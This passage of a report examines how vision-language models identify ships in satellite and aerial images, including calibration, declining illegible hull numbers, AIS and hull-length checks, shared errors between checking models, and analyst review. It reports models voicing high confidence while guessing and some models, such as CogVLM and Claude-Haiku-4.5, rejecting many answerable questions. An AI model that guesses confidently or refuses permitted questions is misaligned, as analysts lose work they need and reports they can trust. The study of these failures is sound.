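A model's internal confidence can also be misleading. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an average internal confidence of 0.999 on 2,000 questions about photographs but answered only 55.6 per cent correctly. The short answers may have inflated the confidence figure.

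The most important question for blurred hull numbers is whether a model's confidence falls as the image gets worse. Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, added simulated fog to 1,000 ordinary photographs and asked five small open models to choose the name of a marked object from four options. In the thickest fog, four models did no better than chance, yet their average stated confidence ranged from 0.61 to 1.00. After their accuracy had fallen halfway to chance, visibility had to drop by at least another factor of six before their confidence fell halfway too.

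The models did much better when the options included "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide", and began declining to answer slightly before their accuracy fell. When the option was "I don't know", one model began declining too late. The test used small models and artificial fog, but the result suggests that a prompt about a ship should offer "the hull number is not legible" as an answer.

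*EarthJev* (2026) applies calibration to questions about land cover in Sentinel-2 images. It gives a probability for each listed option and writes no text. Its training includes the Brier score, the squared difference between a probability and the actual outcome, which penalises confident errors heavily. A model of this kind can't add an invented hull number to its answer. To use it on ships, developers would have to supply the possible names and include a "none of these" option.

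### Training models to decline

Early work on overhead images trained models to reject questions about things the image didn't show. Pang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *H2RSVLM*, assembled about 32,000 answerable questions and 13,000 unanswerable ones. The unanswerable questions asked for the colour or position of absent objects, or for an object's colour in a greyscale image. The group tested the revised model, VHM, against general models of the time:

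| Model | Colour of a visible object, correct (%) | Colour of an absent object, correctly rejected (%) | Colour in a greyscale image, correctly rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VHM | 82 | 93 | 93 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 67 | 23 | 42 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 48 | 8 | 39 |
| CogVLM | 31 | 68 | 100 |

CogVLM rejected every greyscale question but got fewer than a third of the ordinary colour questions right, so a model can score well on refusal by refusing too often. VHM had an advantage because it had trained on questions of the same form. It was much better at rejecting false questions about relative position (88 per cent) than at answering real ones (48 per cent).

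The greyscale questions most resemble the problem of an illegible hull number, because the object is there but the image doesn't record the detail. The other questions, like many in the newer RSHalluShield, depend on a false premise.

Training a model on refusal phrases alone may not help much. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) compared a version of a model trained on blank and mismatched images with one that learned the same refusal wording from real images paired with questions that no still image could answer. The second version declined blank or wrong images less often. For ships, this suggests training on pairs of images with the same question, where the ship's number is legible in only one.

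Newer models often recognise that a question is unanswerable if someone asks them directly. He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, tested 11 models on 300 questions about ordinary photographs, half of them unanswerable. In the full collection, the commonest reason was that the relevant detail was too small or the resolution too low. They put each question to the models in the normal way, then separately asked whether a viewer could answer it from the image. Four of the models scored as follows:

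| Model | Declined unanswerable questions when asked normally (%) | Judged them unanswerable when asked (%) | Judged answerable questions answerable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 22.5 | 96.7 | 76.8 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 14.6 | 98.7 | 38.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.9 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.3 | 96.7 | 86.0 |

An analyst could therefore ask a model whether the hull number is legible before asking what the number is. The risk is that the model wrongly rejects answerable questions. GPT-5.4-mini did so for about a tenth of them, and Claude-Haiku-4.5 for more than 60 per cent.

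He and Chen also trained models to commit to answering or declining before writing anything else. Qwen2.5-VL-7B then made the right choice 88.7 per cent of the time, up from 59.3. They did not test any of this on overhead images.

### From a hull to a name

If the model stops at "destroyer", an analyst can look for the name elsewhere. SynMax's guide starts with measuring the hull, a check that is hard to fool because a ship can't change its length when it broadcasts a false name. If an analyst misplaces each end of a 155 m ship by two pixels, the measured length could be off by up to 1.2 m in an image with 0.3 m pixels, or 8 m in one with 2 m pixels. Only the first measurement is precise enough to rule out a 150 m ship. The ship's width and deck layout can then narrow the list of candidates.

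The analyst can then compare the candidates' AIS tracks with the time and place of the image. A ship moving at 15 knots covers about 460 m a minute, so it could be more than 2 km from a position it broadcast five minutes before the satellite passed. Estimating the position from broadcasts before and after the image is better. The analyst can also eliminate a candidate if its track shows it was in another ocean.

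Port records of arrivals and departures can do the same for ships at a pier. A repeat image may show a deck number that a helicopter covered the first time, or allow the ship to be matched to an earlier sighting with a known name. Researchers can test such matching on SMART-Ship, but Fan and colleagues limited each set of images to a single week, and recognising a ship months later, after a refit, is harder. If the earlier sighting was misnamed, every image matched to it will get the same wrong name.

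AIS is much less useful for warships than for merchant ships. Warships are exempt from the international rules that require AIS and often don't broadcast, so the absence of a destroyer's AIS signal at a naval pier is almost no help in identifying which destroyer is there. AIS data can also be false, because a crew can transmit another ship's name or a wrong position. Measuring the hull reveals a false name if the two ships differ in size, but not if they are sister ships.

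An analyst may therefore have to leave a ship unnamed. A sound report might read: "The ship is a destroyer about 155 m long. The hull number is not legible. AIS places one of three candidates elsewhere. The name is not confirmed." Another analyst can check each statement and add the name later if a better image appears.

### Reading hull markings from the air

An analyst can use a legible hull number to look up a ship's name, then use the name to find its AIS track. If the model misreads a digit, the track will often reveal the mistake by showing that the wrongly named ship was somewhere else, provided that ship broadcasts its position.

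A vessel's registration number is hard to read even in images taken from an aircraft. *Target Vessel Identification in Aerial Search Imagery via MLLM-Based Attribute Extraction*, a paper by Oh, Oh and Lee presented in July 2026, used 17 minutes of Korean coast guard video showing 12 vessels, most of them fishing boats. A vision-language model described each vessel's type, colours, material and markings. Registration numbers were the least reliable of these details. The model read them only when the characters were sharp and high in contrast, and in most frames they were blurred, seen at an angle or partly hidden by reflections. The paper gives no success rate for reading them.

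Oh and colleagues designed their method for searches in which a vessel's AIS position is uncertain, so they did not match the numbers to AIS. Their program instead compared each vessel's description and estimated position with invented accident reports. It ranked the right vessel in the top three in 74 to 77 per cent of cases and in the top five in 91 to 92 per cent, depending on the quality of the report.

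A shortlist is more useful to a rescue crew, who can fly over and look at each vessel, than to an analyst who has to put one name in a report. The invented reports also described the same 12 vessels that appeared in the video, so a crowded port would be a much harder test.

### Why agreement can be misleading

Asking a second model to check a name has the same weakness as taking a majority vote on Penn's picture of the school, because the models may share their mistakes. If two models each misname 20 per cent of ships, and their errors are independent and spread evenly over ten wrong names, they will both give the right name for 64 per cent of ships and the same wrong name for 0.4 per cent. When they agree, they will be right more than 99 per cent of the time.

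| How the models' errors overlap | Share of ships on which they agree | Share of agreed names that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 64.4% | 99.4% |
| Half of each model's errors are the same wrong name | 80% | 87.5% |
| All errors are the same | 100% | 80% |

In the last row, the second model adds no information. Two models can come close to this if they receive the same shrunken image and port name and were trained on similar text. The problem is worse if the second model is also given the first one's answer. A fairer check would give the second model the original crop and no suggested name. Disagreement is then a useful warning, but agreement still does not confirm the name.

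In *From Knowing to Abstaining*, none of the 11 models declined more than 23.3 per cent of the unanswerable questions when asked normally, which is some evidence of a shared weakness. A second model would therefore usually have answered a question that the first should have declined. The study doesn't show how often two models gave the same wrong answer.

If a model guesses a ship's name and searches the web for it, the results will describe that ship's class, length, hull number and home port. These details will probably fit the image, because the model chose a plausible ship, but they would fit a sister ship just as well. The search can therefore confirm that the named ship exists without showing that it is the one in the image. A better search would leave out the guess and look for ships of the observed length that were in the port on the date of the image.

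### Human review

People can catch errors that automated checks miss. For *VLRS-Bench* (2026), a set of reasoning questions about overhead images, nine experts with doctorates reviewed 2,694 items that had already passed automated cross-checks. They rejected 694, or 26 per cent. One rejected question asked why the ground at a sports field was patchy, but the image was too coarse to show whether the cause was pests, faulty irrigation or foot traffic. The 26 per cent includes items rejected for being unclear or too simple, as well as those with false answers, and excludes any bad items the experts missed.

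These experts were looking for faults, whereas a working analyst has a report to finish. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) studied four image analysts in the Brazilian Air Force. After writing a report on a target image without AI, the analysts rated the mental demand at 6 out of 7. They also took a ten-question test on antennas and radio waves, with the manual available, and averaged 8 out of 10 in 26.5 minutes. An offline language model with access to the same manual got the same score in 7.1 minutes.

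Analysts may be tempted to rely on a tool that saves so much time on a tiring task, and may check its answers less carefully. The pilot couldn't test this because none of the analysts worked with the AI. Dantas and colleagues plan to compare manual and assisted work next. They could include some deliberately wrong labels, count how many the analysts accept, and compare that with the errors the same analysts make unaided.

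The order in which an analyst sees the image and the model's answer may also matter. An analyst who sees the model's "112" before looking at the deck may read a smudge as 112. Writing down the visible digits first lets the analyst compare them with the model's answer. In the case CNN reported, officials stopped the boarding only after they went back to the underlying intelligence, and for a ship's name that means the original image.
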